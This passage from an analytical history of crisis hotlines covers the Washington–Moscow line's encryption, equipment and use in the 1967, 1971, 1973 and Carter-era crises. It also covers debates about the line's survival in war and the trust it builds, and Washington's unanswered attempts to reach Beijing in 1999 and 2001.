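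The slow channels therefore made the crisis more dangerous and may have affected the terms of the settlement, but they didn't prevent one. If another plane had strayed on Sunday morning, there might not have been time to improvise.

### The line that Washington and Moscow built

The American paper that proposed the hotline in December 1962 was mostly about accidents. Miller quotes its warning that "sudden and unexplained changes in the military situation" could make war more likely. The stray plane from Alaska is a good example, and a line for explaining such a change has to be fast, private and recognisably official.

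After the two governments signed the 1963 memorandum, each sent the other teleprinters that printed the sender's language. According to *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* (2012), a technical history, four sets of American teleprinters flew to Moscow on an ambassador's plane that July, and four Cyrillic sets reached Washington in August. Each shipment was supposed to include a year's supply of spare parts.

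The hotline's designers chose text because a telephone call pushes a leader to respond at once, perhaps through an interpreter who is guessing at a phrase. A written message leaves a record and gives both sides time to think. Kennedy did talk to the British prime minister by telephone up to three times a day during the Cuban missile crisis, but they shared a language and an alliance. The designers also chose text because engineers in the 1960s could barely encrypt speech well enough for leaders, and neither government wanted to reveal its best encryption methods to the other.

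Text was easier to protect. The line used one-time tape, which works on the pulses that a teleprinter sends for each character. Suppose a character is 10110 and the next five digits on a tape of random digits are 01101. The machine compares them position by position and sends 1 where they differ and 0 where they match:

- Message 10110 with key 01101 gives 11011, which goes down the line.
- Received 11011 with key 01101 gives 10110, the original character.

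An eavesdropper who captures 11011 learns nothing about the character, because every possible character would produce it under some key, and the same is true of a whole message. The method is unbreakable as long as the digits are truly random, nobody else has the tape and nobody uses it twice. It needs no secret machinery, so the two governments could use a Norwegian device that anyone could buy for about $1,000.

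The drawback was that the line needed a continuing supply of tapes. Each government made the tapes for its own messages and sent them by courier to its embassy in the other capital, which passed them on to the terminal there. If a crisis had stopped the couriers for long enough, the tapes would have run out and the line would have stopped working, even with every cable intact.

The teleprinters printed about 66 words a minute, so a 3,000-word letter like Khrushchev's would take 45 minutes to send. The receiving side translates, so its staff see the original text first and can quickly judge how urgent it is. According to 27east's *High-Stakes Hotline*, in a real emergency the American team would telephone the gist to the White House before finishing a translation. The terminal was in the Pentagon, which surprised McNamara when the first Soviet message arrived in 1967. The White House got its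 own terminal only after that.

Operators have tested the line every hour since 1963, according to Maranzani's history of its equipment. Washington sends on even hours and Moscow on odd ones, so each side learns within an hour or two if something has broken. Washington's first message was the typist's sentence about the quick brown fox, and Moscow's described the sun setting over the city. American operators later sent passages from Shakespeare and Mark Twain.

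Accidents did damage the hotline cable. A Danish bulldozer driver cut it near Copenhagen, and a Finnish farmer ploughed it up. When the cable was out, the operators could fall back on the radio circuit.

The two governments have since replaced nearly all the equipment. In 1971 they agreed to send messages through two satellite systems, one American and one Soviet, whose links a plough could not cut. The systems entered service in January 1978, more than six years later. A 1984 agreement added fax machines, which could send maps and photographs as well as text, and operators switched off the teleprinters in 1988. Since January 2008 the leaders' messages have gone by email over two satellite links and a fibre-optic cable, while operators use a chat program to sort out technical problems.

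In peacetime, the equipment on the Washington-Moscow line leaves little to improve. *The Washington-Moscow Hotline* reports that a contractor keeps the US Army's satellite station for the line available more than 99.97% of the time. That allows at most about 2.6 hours of downtime a year, and the other routes should cover most of those. Transmission is almost instantaneous, so a delay like that of the eleven-hour letter could no longer happen between Washington and Moscow.

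### Would the line survive a war?

Schelling and other strategists wanted the hotline to help end a nuclear war as well as prevent one, because leaders would have to agree on where to stop. Miller quotes Schelling's view that ending an unintended war would be harder and more important than any problem a modern country had faced, and that some kind of communication would be central to it. For example, a government that had destroyed one military base and wanted to stop there would have to tell the other side before it retaliated with full force.

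The hotline may not work once a nuclear war has begun. Miller cites a Harvard group that warned in 1983 that it might not survive "any but the most limited nuclear exchange". The Australian defence scholar Desmond Ball concluded in 1991 that nobody had designed it to function in a war. Its terminals are in and around the two capitals, which are obvious targets. Ball found it ironic that the line could fail when most of the deaths were still to come. Both warnings predate the present equipment, whose details are secret, so outsiders can't say how much better it would do.

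Founders Pledge's *Call me, maybe?*, a review of hotlines for philanthropists, lists several ways existing hotlines might fail. A nuclear explosion high above the ground produces an electromagnetic pulse, which can send damaging currents through cables and electronics over a huge area. A cyberattack could disable the computers at either end without damaging the circuits. Solar storms can disrupt satellites and radio.

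A solar storm can both cut a hotline and cause the false alarm that the hotline is needed to clear up. In 1967 solar flares knocked out American early-warning radars, and air force officers suspected that the Soviet Union was jamming them in preparation for an attack. Bomber crews were getting ready to take off when a new solar forecasting centre explained that flares were the cause. If the flares had also cut the hotline to Moscow, the outage would have looked like more evidence of an attack.

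The main finding of Founders Pledge is that using hotlines to limit or end a nuclear war "remains untested", so all the evidence about hotlines comes from lesser crises. Founders Pledge still sees a high expected value in lines that could survive one, because an all-out nuclear war would kill so many more people than a limited one.

The full report illustrates this with a rough calculation. It assumes a 1% chance of nuclear war each year, with a limited war killing 1 million people and an all-out war killing 1 billion. One nuclear war in five becomes all-out. If a stronger hotline prevented just one in a thousand of those escalations, the share would fall from 20% to 19.98%, and the expected saving would be:

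0.01 × 0.0002 × about 1 billion = about 2,000 lives a year

That is a lot for such a small improvement, but the "one in a thousand" figure is invented, and the answer depends on it. Moral hazard could also cancel the gain, if leaders who trusted the hotline became more willing to start a limited nuclear war. On the same figures, a rise in the yearly chance of nuclear war from 1% to 1.001% would erase the whole benefit, and nobody can measure a difference that small. The calculation is a good reason to take the question seriously, but it gives little support to any particular answer.

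### Could someone fake a message?

A line can also fail by delivering a false message. With one-time tape, a forger who lacked the tape could produce only gibberish. But someone who controlled the cable and already knew a message's exact wording could change chosen letters by flipping digits in transit. Modern systems detect such changes with a coded checksum that won't match if anyone alters the text.

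The people operating the system are another risk. A 1985 presidential directive required two people to take part in releasing any message from an American terminal, so that nobody could send one by mistake.

A plain, well-tested text line is more valuable than it looks, because a voice is probably easier to fake than an encrypted email. American and Russian presidents now talk on a separate voice line, usually by appointment so that interpreters can be there, which makes impersonation difficult. An unexpected call to a minister's mobile phone during a crisis has no such protection, and AI can now imitate a familiar voice. Even if nobody fakes a call, a president can dismiss an unwelcome but genuine warning as possibly fake, or deny having sent a threat they regret.

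### Is a stronger line wasted if nobody answers?

The Institute for Security and Technology has proposed CATALINK, a separate emergency network that several nuclear-armed states could join and use in the worst conditions. Leaders would send short encrypted texts from simple devices, built to open designs that every government could inspect, and the network would pass the messages along whatever routes still worked.

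Having several routes helps if they fail independently. Suppose three routes each have a 40% chance of surviving an attack. The chance that at least one survives is 1 − 0.6³, or 78%. But all three are useless if the attack destroys either terminal. If there is a 50% chance of that, the chance of a working link falls to 39%, and no number of extra routes could raise it above 50%. So the design has to protect the people and devices at each end, or let them move, as well as adding routes.

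Stronger equipment won't help if the other side doesn't answer, and a government that ignores a working hotline in peacetime would presumably ignore a hardened one too. Founders Pledge takes this objection seriously and recommends finding out whether hotlines work at all, and in particular why China has repeatedly failed to answer, before paying to strengthen them.

This argument is persuasive for ordinary incidents, where the lines already work, but weaker for nuclear war. By Schelling's reasoning, two governments that both fear annihilation have much more to gain from answering than two governments arguing over an apology, so a refusal in peacetime is poor evidence of what either would do after the first nuclear explosion. Availability would also be far lower by then. If availability is 10%, willingness is 30%, and capacity to answer and credibility are 50% each, the chance of success is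 0.75%. Raising willingness to 80% would bring it to 2%, while raising availability to 60% would bring it to 4.5%. These numbers are invented too, but hardening the lines is wasted only if willingness is close to zero, and availability can be the main limit even when willingness is fairly low.

Research into whether hotlines help is cheap compared with building one, so it makes sense to start with the research. But governments can't wait for a complete answer, since the only real test of a wartime hotline is a nuclear war. They also can't put off building a hotline until they find they want one. Even in a period of fairly good relations, Washington and Moscow needed more than six years to get their satellite link working.

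## What did the Moscow–Washington hotline change once it existed?

After the hotline opened in August 1963, operators sent test messages, but leaders sent nothing of substance until June 1967, when Israel went to war with Egypt, Jordan and Syria. The leaders' messages from that week are now public, and many show the minute they were sent and received. They are the best evidence of what a fast line adds when both leaders want to talk.

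### Nineteen messages in six days

In May 1967 Egypt expelled United Nations troops from the Sinai Peninsula and closed the Straits of Tiran, Israel's route to the Red Sea. Israel attacked on 5 June and was soon winning on every front. The Soviet Union armed Egypt and Syria, and the United States was Israel's ally, so either superpower might have had to choose between abandoning a client and fighting the other superpower.

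The two governments contacted each other within hours. The US secretary of state, Dean Rusk, wrote to the Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, through ordinary channels at 5:25 a.m. Washington time. The Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, chose the hotline, and Washington received his message at 7:59 a.m., according to the State Department's *Editorial Note*.

Kosygin wanted to know that President Lyndon Johnson himself was at the other end. Davis's *Memorandum of Conversation* records the memories of Llewellyn Thompson, the US ambassador to Moscow, who was in the White House that week. The Russians asked more than once when Johnson would arrive. The American operators asked Moscow how to address the premier, and Johnson's first reply was then addressed to "Comrade Kosygin". Ambassador Dobrynin, who was at the Moscow end, later told Thompson that the Russians had wondered whether the president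 was making fun of them.

Simon and Simon (2017), in *The Soviet Use of the Moscow-Washington Hotline in the Six-Day War*, count 19 messages between Johnson and Kosygin. The Liberty Incident website gives a total of 20 because American operators also used the line to resend Rusk's letter. Most of the times below come from the State Department's *Six Days of War, June 5–10, 1967*, and from the documents in Jewish Virtual Library's *Lyndon Johnson Administration*. The last column gives the time from transmission until Johnson received Kosygin's message or the Soviet terminal received Johnson's. A dash marks a message left out of that comparison.

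| Sent (Washington time) | Writer | Substance | Minutes to arrive |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 June, before 8 a.m. | Kosygin | Great powers should stop the war; Johnson should restrain Israel | – |
| 5 June, 8:47 a.m. | Johnson | Agrees, and points to the UN Security Council | – |
| 6 June, 5:34 a.m. | Kosygin | Wants a ceasefire and withdrawal behind the armistice lines | – |
| 6 June, 10:02 a.m. | Johnson | Recommends an American draft; complains about Soviet press claims | – |
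| 6 June, 6:07 p.m. | Kosygin | Accepts a simple ceasefire | 8 |
| 6 June, 8:23 p.m. | Johnson | Confirms the ceasefire resolution | 5 |
| 7 June, 8:18 a.m. | Kosygin | Sets out the Soviet position and asks for effective measures | 16 |
| 7 June, 11:18 a.m. | Johnson | Reports on the ceasefire; protests again about false charges | 7 |
| 8 June, 9:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Demands Israeli withdrawal | 43 |
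| 8 June, 11:17 a.m. | Johnson | Explains a flight of aircraft to the USS Liberty | 7 |
| 8 June, 12:01 p.m. | Johnson | Describes American pressure for a ceasefire | 4 |
| 8 June, 12:20 p.m. | Kosygin | Has passed the Liberty notice to Egypt | 10 |
| 8 June, later | Johnson | Thanks Kosygin | – |
| 10 June, 8:48 a.m. | Kosygin | Threatens military action unless Israel stops | 17 |
| 10 June, 9:39 a.m. | Johnson | Believes Israel is stopping; asks for help reaching Syria | – |
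| 10 June, 9:44 a.m. | Kosygin | Israel is still advancing towards Damascus | 21 |
| 10 June, 10:58 a.m. | Johnson | Israel has accepted a ceasefire; has Moscow pressed Syria? | – |
| 10 June, 11:31 a.m. | Kosygin | Has contacted Damascus | 12 |
| 10 June, 11:58 a.m. | Johnson | Hopes for a lasting peace | 1 |

Kosygin's seven hotline messages with recorded times took a median of 16 minutes to reach Johnson, including a quick translation. Khrushchev's private letter of October 1962 had taken about eleven and a half hours. On the morning of 10 June 1967, Moscow answered one message five minutes after Washington sent it.

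### A fast line between slow governments

Most of the remaining delay occurred inside the governments. The Politburo, the Soviet Union's highest decision-making body, settled its ceasefire terms during the night of 5 June. Simon and Simon find that ten hours then passed before anyone sent them to Johnson.

Johnson's reply on the morning of 6 June recommended a resolution combining a ceasefire with prompt withdrawal, which was close to what Kosygin had asked for. The reply reached Moscow before 11 a.m. Washington time, but Kosygin didn't answer until the evening. By then the Soviet ambassador at the United Nations, Nikolai Fedorenko, had accepted a ceasefire that didn't mention withdrawal. Thompson remembered that White House officials were elated, because they would probably have agreed to withdrawal as well.

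Thompson believed that Fedorenko had accepted a resolution "Kosygin now wanted to get away from". Simon and Simon's account, which draws on a Soviet diplomat's memoir, makes it seem less likely that Fedorenko blundered. Gromyko's new instructions allowed the ambassador to settle for a ceasefire alone if he could get nothing better. Moscow was in such a hurry that a deputy foreign minister phoned New York on an open line to say the instructions were coming.

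Either way, the Soviet Union accepted less than Johnson had already offered in writing, and two days later Kosygin was still asking for withdrawal. The limiting factor that day was how quickly the Soviet government could respond. Kosygin could read Johnson's offer within the hour, but his government needed much longer to compare it with the talks in New York and instruct its ambassador.

### The attack on the Liberty

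On 8 June Israeli aircraft and torpedo boats attacked an American intelligence ship, the USS Liberty, apparently in error. The US Sixth Fleet sent warplanes towards it. Anyone in Moscow who saw them approaching the war zone could have concluded that the United States was joining the fighting.

A State Department official telephoned the Soviet embassy in Washington at 10:15 a.m. to explain. Johnson sent a hotline message at 11:17, assuring Kosygin that "investigation is the sole purpose of this flight of aircraft". According to Simon and Simon, Kosygin first heard of the attack from the hotline, although the Soviet embassy had known for an hour. Within another hour, Kosygin told Johnson that he had forwarded the message to Egypt's president, Gamal Abdel Nasser. Thompson called this a very successful use of the line and thought it made a big impression on the Russians.

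Johnson's notice was less accurate than its reputation suggests. The fleet commander's order of 9:39 a.m., reprinted by Jewish Virtual Library, allowed the pilots to use "force including destruction as necessary" to protect the ship. At 10:40 the commander ordered, "Recall all strikes." Johnson explained the flight 37 minutes after the recall and did not mention that the pilots had been allowed to use force.

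The message was still worth sending, since Soviet observers might have reported the planes before anyone noticed them leaving. But it depended on Kosygin taking Johnson's word for what the pilots were doing. If the Soviets had intercepted the order to use force, Johnson's honest reassurance could have looked like a lie.

### Kosygin's warning of 10 June

By 10 June Israeli troops were advancing into Syria despite three ceasefire resolutions. Kosygin wrote that unless the fighting stopped in the next few hours, Moscow would act on its own and take whatever steps were necessary, "including military". He warned that the superpowers might then collide, causing "a grave catastrophe".

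Saunders's *Memorandum for the Record* gives CIA director Richard Helms's recollections of the meeting in the White House Situation Room. Thompson checked the Russian text to make sure it contained the word "military". People spoke in the lowest voices Helms had ever heard at such a meeting. Under Secretary of State Nicholas Katzenbach left early to press the Israeli ambassador for a ceasefire.

McNamara proposed turning the Sixth Fleet towards the eastern Mediterranean. Helms pointed out that the Soviet submarines following the fleet would report the turn to Moscow immediately. Johnson told McNamara to go ahead. On the hotline, however, Johnson made no threats. Some advisers had worried that too polite an answer would look like backing down, but he sent a calm one and asked Kosygin for help in reaching Syria, where the United States no longer had an embassy.

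Using ships to show resolve and words to offer a way out may not have worked as neatly as it appears. Simon and Simon (2020), in *Trusting through the Moscow-Washington hotline*, cite research which found that the order to the fleet went out too late to influence the Soviet position. The news that eased the tension in the Situation Room also came from outside the hotline. Officials learned from watching the Security Council on television that Israel had accepted the UN's ceasefire arrangements.

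The exchange was also faster than a KGB effort to learn how the Americans would react if Soviet forces intervened. Boris Sedov, a KGB officer, was to find out from a State Department official over lunch, but the two men met too late to make a difference. If the morning's messages had gone badly, the Politburo would have had to decide without Sedov's answer.

### Which decisions did the messages affect?

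The hotline's clearest effect was on Soviet propaganda. Egypt claimed that American planes had joined the Israeli attack, and Soviet media repeated the charge. American diplomats complained, with little result. Johnson then objected over the hotline that it "does not help to charge the United States as a participant in aggression" (*Message From President Johnson to Premier Kosygin*). After his message, the Soviet government asked its ships in the Mediterranean what they had seen, and the charge disappeared from Soviet media.

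This is good evidence because the complaint was much the same and the main difference was the channel. Kosygin also told Egypt's ambassador that Johnson had personally ruled out American involvement. But Kosygin had never believed the Egyptian claim, so Johnson's message probably changed how Soviet officials responded to the claim more than what they thought of it. Kosygin did not tell Johnson what the inquiry had found, and American diplomats kept rebutting the claim for days.

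Kosygin's warning of 10 June plausibly made Washington press Israel harder, since Katzenbach left the meeting to do so. This may not have mattered much, because Johnson had been pressing for a ceasefire all week and Israel already held the ground it wanted. The ceasefire resolutions came out of the talks in New York. The hotline probably removed some misunderstandings and sped up the last few hours, but there is little sign that it decided how the war ended.

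### Using a line that was no longer the fastest

By the late 1960s, ordinary diplomatic communications were at least as fast as the hotline. Simon and Simon therefore find it puzzling that leaders kept using the hotline.

During the India–Pakistan war of December 1971, Washington backed Pakistan and Moscow backed India, which was winning. President Richard Nixon told the Soviet leadership over the hotline that "time is of the essence to avoid consequences neither of us want". Kissinger later described the message as pressure, and Miller sees it as a mix of threat and ultimatum, much like Kosygin's message in 1967. The war ended that month after Pakistan's forces in the east surrendered, so it is hard to attribute any effect to the message.

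The October 1973 war shows more clearly how leaders chose between channels. Egypt and Syria attacked Israel on 6 October, and the superpowers again backed opposite sides. Nixon and the Soviet leader, Leonid Brezhnev, sent each other 30 messages that month. Twenty-two went through ordinary diplomatic channels, mainly through Ambassador Dobrynin, and eight went by hotline.

| October 1973 | Route | What the leaders discussed |
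|---|---|---|
| 6–22 October | Ordinary channels | Ceasefire terms, including Kissinger's trip to Moscow |
| 23 October | Hotline, five messages | Israel's breach of the ceasefire; a second UN resolution |
| 24–25 October | Ordinary channels | Brezhnev's proposal to send troops; Nixon's reply |
| 26–27 October | Hotline, three messages | The American alert; supplies for a trapped Egyptian army |

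On the first day, Kissinger suggested that Dobrynin use the hotline to consult Moscow, but Dobrynin telephoned through the White House switchboard because the hotline was for leaders.

On 24 October 1973, Brezhnev sent the most dangerous message of the Arab–Israeli war, and he did not use the hotline. He proposed a joint Soviet–American force to save the Egyptian Third Army, which Israel had surrounded, and warned that Soviet troops might go alone. The United States raised its military alert level to DEFCON 3. Brezhnev waited eight hours for Nixon's answer because American officials were deciding what to do, not because of the equipment.

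Brezhnev used the hotline again late on 26 October, after Nixon described the contents of the earlier letter at a press conference. Nixon replied at 1 a.m., promising to pass on a request to let supplies through, and reported seven hours later that Israel had let a convoy reach the Third Army. The exchange may have sped up the convoy, although Washington was already pressing Israel.

### Does the hotline create trust?

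Simon and Simon argue that leaders have kept using the line because it lets them trust each other briefly despite their distrust. In their account, trust is a role that a person can adopt. A leader who writes on the hotline acts as if the rival were trustworthy, which invites the rival to act the same way. Sociologists call this altercasting. The resulting trust covers little more than the belief that neither side wants a nuclear war, and it lasts at most until the crisis ends.

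They expect this only under three conditions:

- Both leaders see the situation as a crisis.
- The messages stay private and pass only between the leaders.
- The leaders don't already have enough personal trust to rely on.

They tested the idea with process tracing, a method of reconstructing events step by step from documents and checking whether each step fits the explanation. They listed signs of trust, such as sharing sensitive information and asking for help, and signs of distrust, such as threats and hedging. Then they looked for a change in these signs when the leaders moved to the hotline.

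In a letter of 27 May 1967, sent through ordinary channels, Soviet premier Kosygin blamed Johnson in advance for any Israeli attack and threatened to help the victims. On the hotline on 5 June, he wrote of "the duty of all great powers" to stop the fighting, and Johnson answered in nearly the same words. When the Soviet side revealed on 8 June that the leaders were using the line, the White House kept the contents of the messages private. In 1973 Nixon and Brezhnev began with a good deal of personal trust, and Brezhnev turned to the hotline when that trust started to fail.

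But war had broken out between Kosygin's two messages of 1967, and Moscow's allies were losing, which alone would give him good reason to sound more cooperative. Simon and Simon also chose both cases partly because they ended in cooperation, so the cases can't show how often private hotline messages fail to produce it.

The same two scholars had read Kosygin's first message differently in a 2017 article, arguing that the Politburo had probably planned it before the war to gain time for the Arab armies. The message was vague and mentioned only fighting between Israel and Egypt, although Jordan and Syria had been at war for hours. The scholars conceded that Moscow might not have known about the other fronts. Kosygin had also inspected the hotline machine before the war and remarked that it might soon be needed.

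A delaying tactic and an offer of temporary trust could look the same in writing. Simon and Simon accept this but argue that acting as if one trusts has the same consequences as trusting. The consequences differ, however, once a leader hedges elsewhere, as Johnson did when he turned the fleet while writing calmly to Kosygin.

Miller's view, which needs fewer assumptions, is that the hotline "is simply another instrument in the hands of states". Leaders can use it to reassure, threaten or deceive, or they can ignore it. Miller also observes that the superpowers mostly used it during other countries' wars, when their own forces might collide. Schelling's account of mutual fear would predict that they cooperate in such cases even without trust, since neither superpower stood to gain from a clash.

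Miller's view does not explain why Johnson's complaint about the Soviet press worked on the hotline after it had failed elsewhere. Trust is one possible reason, but a simpler one is that a personal message from the president went straight to the Politburo, which could order an inquiry, while a diplomat's complaint went to officials who could not. On this evidence, the hotline seems to have added attention and authority more than trust.

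### How Carter and Brezhnev fell out on the hotline

President Jimmy Carter used the hotline in six episodes, starting the exchange each time. Simon and Simon (2024), in *Emotion norm violations in small communities*, studied these exchanges to see what happens when leaders break the hotline's unwritten rules. Working separately, they coded the emotions in each message, comparing them with lists of feelings linked to trust and distrust. They then checked the results against memoirs and government records.

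Carter's first hotline message, in March 1977, concerned arms control talks. No crisis was under way, and the Soviet side privately asked him not to use the line like that again. An exchange in October 1978 about the civil war in Lebanon went well. Carter admitted that Washington had trouble influencing Syria and asked Brezhnev to try, and Brezhnev asked Carter to restrain Israel.

In February 1979 China invaded Vietnam, a Soviet ally, shortly after the Chinese leader Deng Xiaoping had visited Washington. Carter wanted to assure Brezhnev that the United States had not been party to the plan. The hotline delivered his message intact, but the text called for restraint and left out that assurance. Brezhnev replied that such appeals should go to China, and asked whether the timing of Deng's visit was "a simple coincidence".

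That September Carter demanded the removal of a Soviet brigade from Cuba. It had been there since 1962, and Brezhnev refused.

The worst hotline exchange came on 29 December 1979, after Soviet troops had invaded Afghanistan and killed its leader. Carter called the invasion "a clear threat to peace", accused Moscow of lying about an Afghan invitation, and warned that relations would suffer everywhere unless the troops withdrew. Brezhnev called the accusations "impermissible". He mocked Carter's advice by offering some of his own, and asked whether Washington had consulted Moscow before massing warships near Iran. Carter then told a television interviewer that Brezhnev's answer was false.

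Simon and Simon conclude that by then the two leaders had stopped pretending to show the trust the line was meant to convey. They did not agree that they faced a superpower emergency, neither was looking for a joint solution, and Carter discussed Brezhnev's reply in public. Brezhnev had reacted mildly to the first breach, in 1977, but had since answered angrily and suspiciously over Vietnam and scornfully over Cuba. Simon and Simon think he kept replying mainly to keep the line available for later crises.

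This describes the quarrel well, but Carter's demand may matter more than how he made it. He wanted Brezhnev to abandon an invasion already under way, and Brezhnev would probably have refused a politer message too, though more politely. The Lebanon exchange also broke the emergency rule, yet it went smoothly because each leader wanted help with the other's ally. Kosygin and Johnson had been in the same position over Syria in 1967. The hotline seems to have worked best when each side could help the other without giving up much.

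Careless use of the hotline still had drawbacks. In December 1980, when Washington feared a Soviet invasion of Poland, Carter's national security adviser, Zbigniew Brzezinski, wanted to use the hotline to warn Moscow, arguing that "we had used the hotline before in non-crisis situations". Carter sent a 134-word note, mainly to announce a public statement, and Brezhnev did not reply. Simon and Simon suggest that Moscow could safely ignore Carter because he had just lost an election. But the note did not ask for a reply, so little can be inferred from Brezhnev's silence. The Soviet Union did not invade, but nobody can tell whether the warning contributed.

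### When nobody used it

Moscow and Washington did not use the hotline when Soviet-led forces invaded Czechoslovakia in August 1968. According to the 2017 article, it was next used four years after June 1967. Dobrynin told Johnson about the invasion in person that evening. The United States was not going to fight for Czechoslovakia and the Soviet Union was not going to negotiate over it, so the two governments had little left to discuss over a faster line.

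On 1 September 1983 a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner that had strayed into Soviet airspace, killing all 269 people on board. A leaders' hotline was poorly suited to preventing this, because officers in the Soviet Far East were making the decisions and would have needed Moscow to contact Washington for them. Afterwards the two governments argued in public over blame.

Two months later, a NATO exercise called Able Archer rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet officials feared it could be cover for a real attack, though historians disagree about how serious this fear was. A better hotline would not have helped either side. If the Americans didn't know they were frightening anyone, they had no reason to call. The Soviets could have asked, but asking would have revealed their fear, and a government planning a surprise attack would have denied it anyway.

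Simon and Simon (2004), in *The Hot Line in the Cold War*, concluded that the superpowers never used the hotline in a direct conflict with each other. Their cases end with Poland in 1980, so this is only indirect evidence about 1983.

### How often did leaders use the line?

Historians' counts of how often leaders used the hotline differ widely. The published messages, many marked with operators' times, show that leaders did use the original teleprinter link. The historian Bernd Greiner is therefore wrong when he says in DW's *Ukraine war* (2023) that operators only tested it and that leaders picked up the telephone in 1967 and 1973.

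| Episode | Line available | Used | Purpose | Apparent effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Six-Day War, June 1967 | Yes | 19 messages | Ceasefire, explanation, threat | Cleared up misunderstandings; may have hastened the end |
| Czechoslovakia, August 1968 | Yes | No | – | Dobrynin informed Johnson in person |
| India–Pakistan, December 1971 | Yes | At least 1 | Pressure on Moscow | Unclear |
| October war, 1973 | Yes | 8 | Enforcing a ceasefire | May have helped supplies through |
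| Arms control, March 1977 | Yes | 1 | Softening a dispute | Calmer reply, by ordinary channels; Soviet complaint about misuse |
| Lebanon, October 1978 | Yes | 2 | Cooperation over allies | Friendly exchange |
| China–Vietnam, February 1979 | Yes | 2 | Meant as reassurance | More suspicion |
| Soviet brigade in Cuba, September 1979 | Yes | 2, perhaps 3 | Demand for withdrawal | Refusal |
| Afghanistan, December 1979 | Yes | 2 | Demand and warning | Refusal and a public quarrel |
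| Poland, December 1980 | Yes | 1, perhaps 2 | Warning | No reply; no invasion |
| Korean airliner, September 1983 | Yes | Apparently not | – | – |
| Able Archer, November 1983 | Yes | Apparently not | – | – |

Much of the disagreement about how often the hotline was used comes from whether people count crises or messages. The table contains nine episodes of use and at least 38 messages between leaders, or 41 with Rusk's resent letter and Carter's two uncertain messages. So "a handful of times" is roughly right for crises and "dozens" is right for messages.

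Simon and Simon's 2017 article gives eleven known episodes of hotline use during the Cold War, two more than the table. Eleven is a minimum, since both governments could have kept other exchanges secret. The hourly tests, nearly 9,000 a year, show only that the line was working.

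## What happened when Washington tried to reach Beijing?

Chinese leaders have often not replied when Washington tried to reach them during a crisis, although the two governments have spent almost thirty years adding ways to talk. By contrast, Brezhnev wrote back to Carter even though he was furious with him over Afghanistan.

### What the two governments built

| Date | Arrangement | Whom it connects | Trouble shortly before |
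|---|---|---|---|
| January 1998 | Military Maritime Consultative Agreement | Officers who meet to discuss safety at sea and in the air | – |
| April 1998 | Leaders' telephone line | The two presidents | Taiwan Strait confrontation, 1996 |
| 2008 | Defense Telephone Link | Defence ministries | Chinese anti-satellite test and refusal of a US port call, 2007 |
| 2014 | Memoranda on notifying major military activities and on conduct in close encounters | Defence ministries; ships' and aircraft crews | US indictment of alleged Chinese military hackers |
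| 2015 | Video calls on the Defense Telephone Link | Defence ministries | – |
| 2020 | Crisis communications working group | Defence officials | Closure of China's consulate in Houston |

*Seatbelts for Speeders* (Freeman and McFarland, 2026) finds that China tends to suspend contacts during a crisis and negotiate new ones afterwards. Clinton and the Chinese president, Jiang Zemin, agreed on the leaders' line at a Washington summit in 1997, and their foreign ministers announced it in April 1998, which is why published sources give two dates for it. A separate line for cybercrime followed in 2016.

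The maritime agreement has mostly led to meetings. Michael Green, who advised George W. Bush on Asia, says in The Christian Science Monitor's *US-China conundrum* (2023) that it was also meant to let the American commander in the Pacific quickly reach a Chinese equivalent, but "it didn't work."

To use the Defense Telephone Link, one capital asks the other for a call or video conference on encrypted lines. The agreement allows 48 hours or more for a response, though ministers may talk sooner, according to Fortune's *U.S. military called China on a crisis hotline*. David Sedney, the Pentagon official who negotiated the link, told Fortune that Chinese staff answered test calls and said thank you for holiday greetings. When asked about anything sensitive, they promised to check with their leaders, and then nothing happened. Both kinds of call used the same line, so faulty equipment can't explain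 the difference.

### The Belgrade embassy bombing, 1999

On 7 May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, an American aircraft bombed the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. Washington called it a mistake. Crowds in Beijing attacked the US embassy with stones and trapped the ambassador, James Sasser, inside. Clinton wanted to explain the bombing to Jiang and ask for help restraining the crowds.

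Freeman and McFarland write that Jiang refused to answer Clinton's call for several days. But the White House press secretary, Joe Lockhart, said at a briefing that week that Clinton had sent a diplomatic message saying he was willing to talk by telephone "when President Jiang is ready". So Jiang seems to have left an invitation unanswered, and Clinton may never have placed a call on the leaders' line.

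Jiang did talk to the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, on 10 May over the hotline between Moscow and Beijing, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Hotline Between China, U.S. Runs Cold in Crisis* (1999). The same day, China suspended talks with Washington on human rights and arms control, RFE/RL reported. China also broke off military contacts.

Clinton's written apology reached Beijing days before he spoke to Jiang. A Chinese Foreign Ministry chronology records a letter of regret on 9 May. The two presidents spoke by phone on the night of 14 May, and Clinton promised an investigation, according to the ministry's *Chinese and U.S. Presidents Held Phone Conference* (2000). In a statement published by the USC U.S.-China Institute, a US official complained of an "inexplicable delay" in Jiang's taking the call. The official added that Chinese state media had held back reports of the American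 apologies for several crucial days, while the US embassy was in danger.

Ten years earlier, after the killings around Tiananmen Square, President George H. W. Bush tried to telephone China's top leader, Deng Xiaoping. There was no hotline then, and nobody answered. The two governments had a hotline by 1999, but it made no obvious difference.

The Soviet Union had run into the same problem. During border fighting in 1969, Premier Kosygin tried to reach Mao Zedong by hotline. The Chinese operator called Kosygin a revisionist and declined to connect him. Zhou Enlai, who told Nixon the story three years later, said the operator had acted without orders and thought it was funny.

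### The collision near Hainan, 2001

On the morning of Sunday 1 April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US Navy EP-3 surveillance plane about 70 miles off the Chinese island of Hainan. The fighter's pilot, Wang Wei, was never found. The EP-3 made an emergency landing at a base on Hainan, and China held its 24 crew members for eleven days.

Two claims about this crisis appear often in writing about hotlines: that the Chinese foreign ministry kept the US ambassador, Joseph Prueher, waiting for 12 hours, and that President George W. Bush tried 12 times to reach Jiang.

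The ambassador's long wait is well documented. As the crisis ended, the Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that Prueher had needed almost half a day to find someone at the ministry to talk to. Darryl Johnson, a State Department official who worked on the crisis, says in *A U.S.-Chinese Mid-Air Collision and the Letter of Two Sorries* (2016), from ADST's diplomatic oral history archive, that Prueher sought a meeting from about 8 a.m. and got one at 7 p.m., "almost 12 hours after the event". In The Wire China's *Eleven Days* (2026), Prueher remembers an urgent summons at about 9 p.m. These times imply a wait of about 11 to 13 hours. The ministry was not accepting the embassy's calls during that time, and by the time it sent for Prueher it had chosen a negotiator and prepared five accusations.

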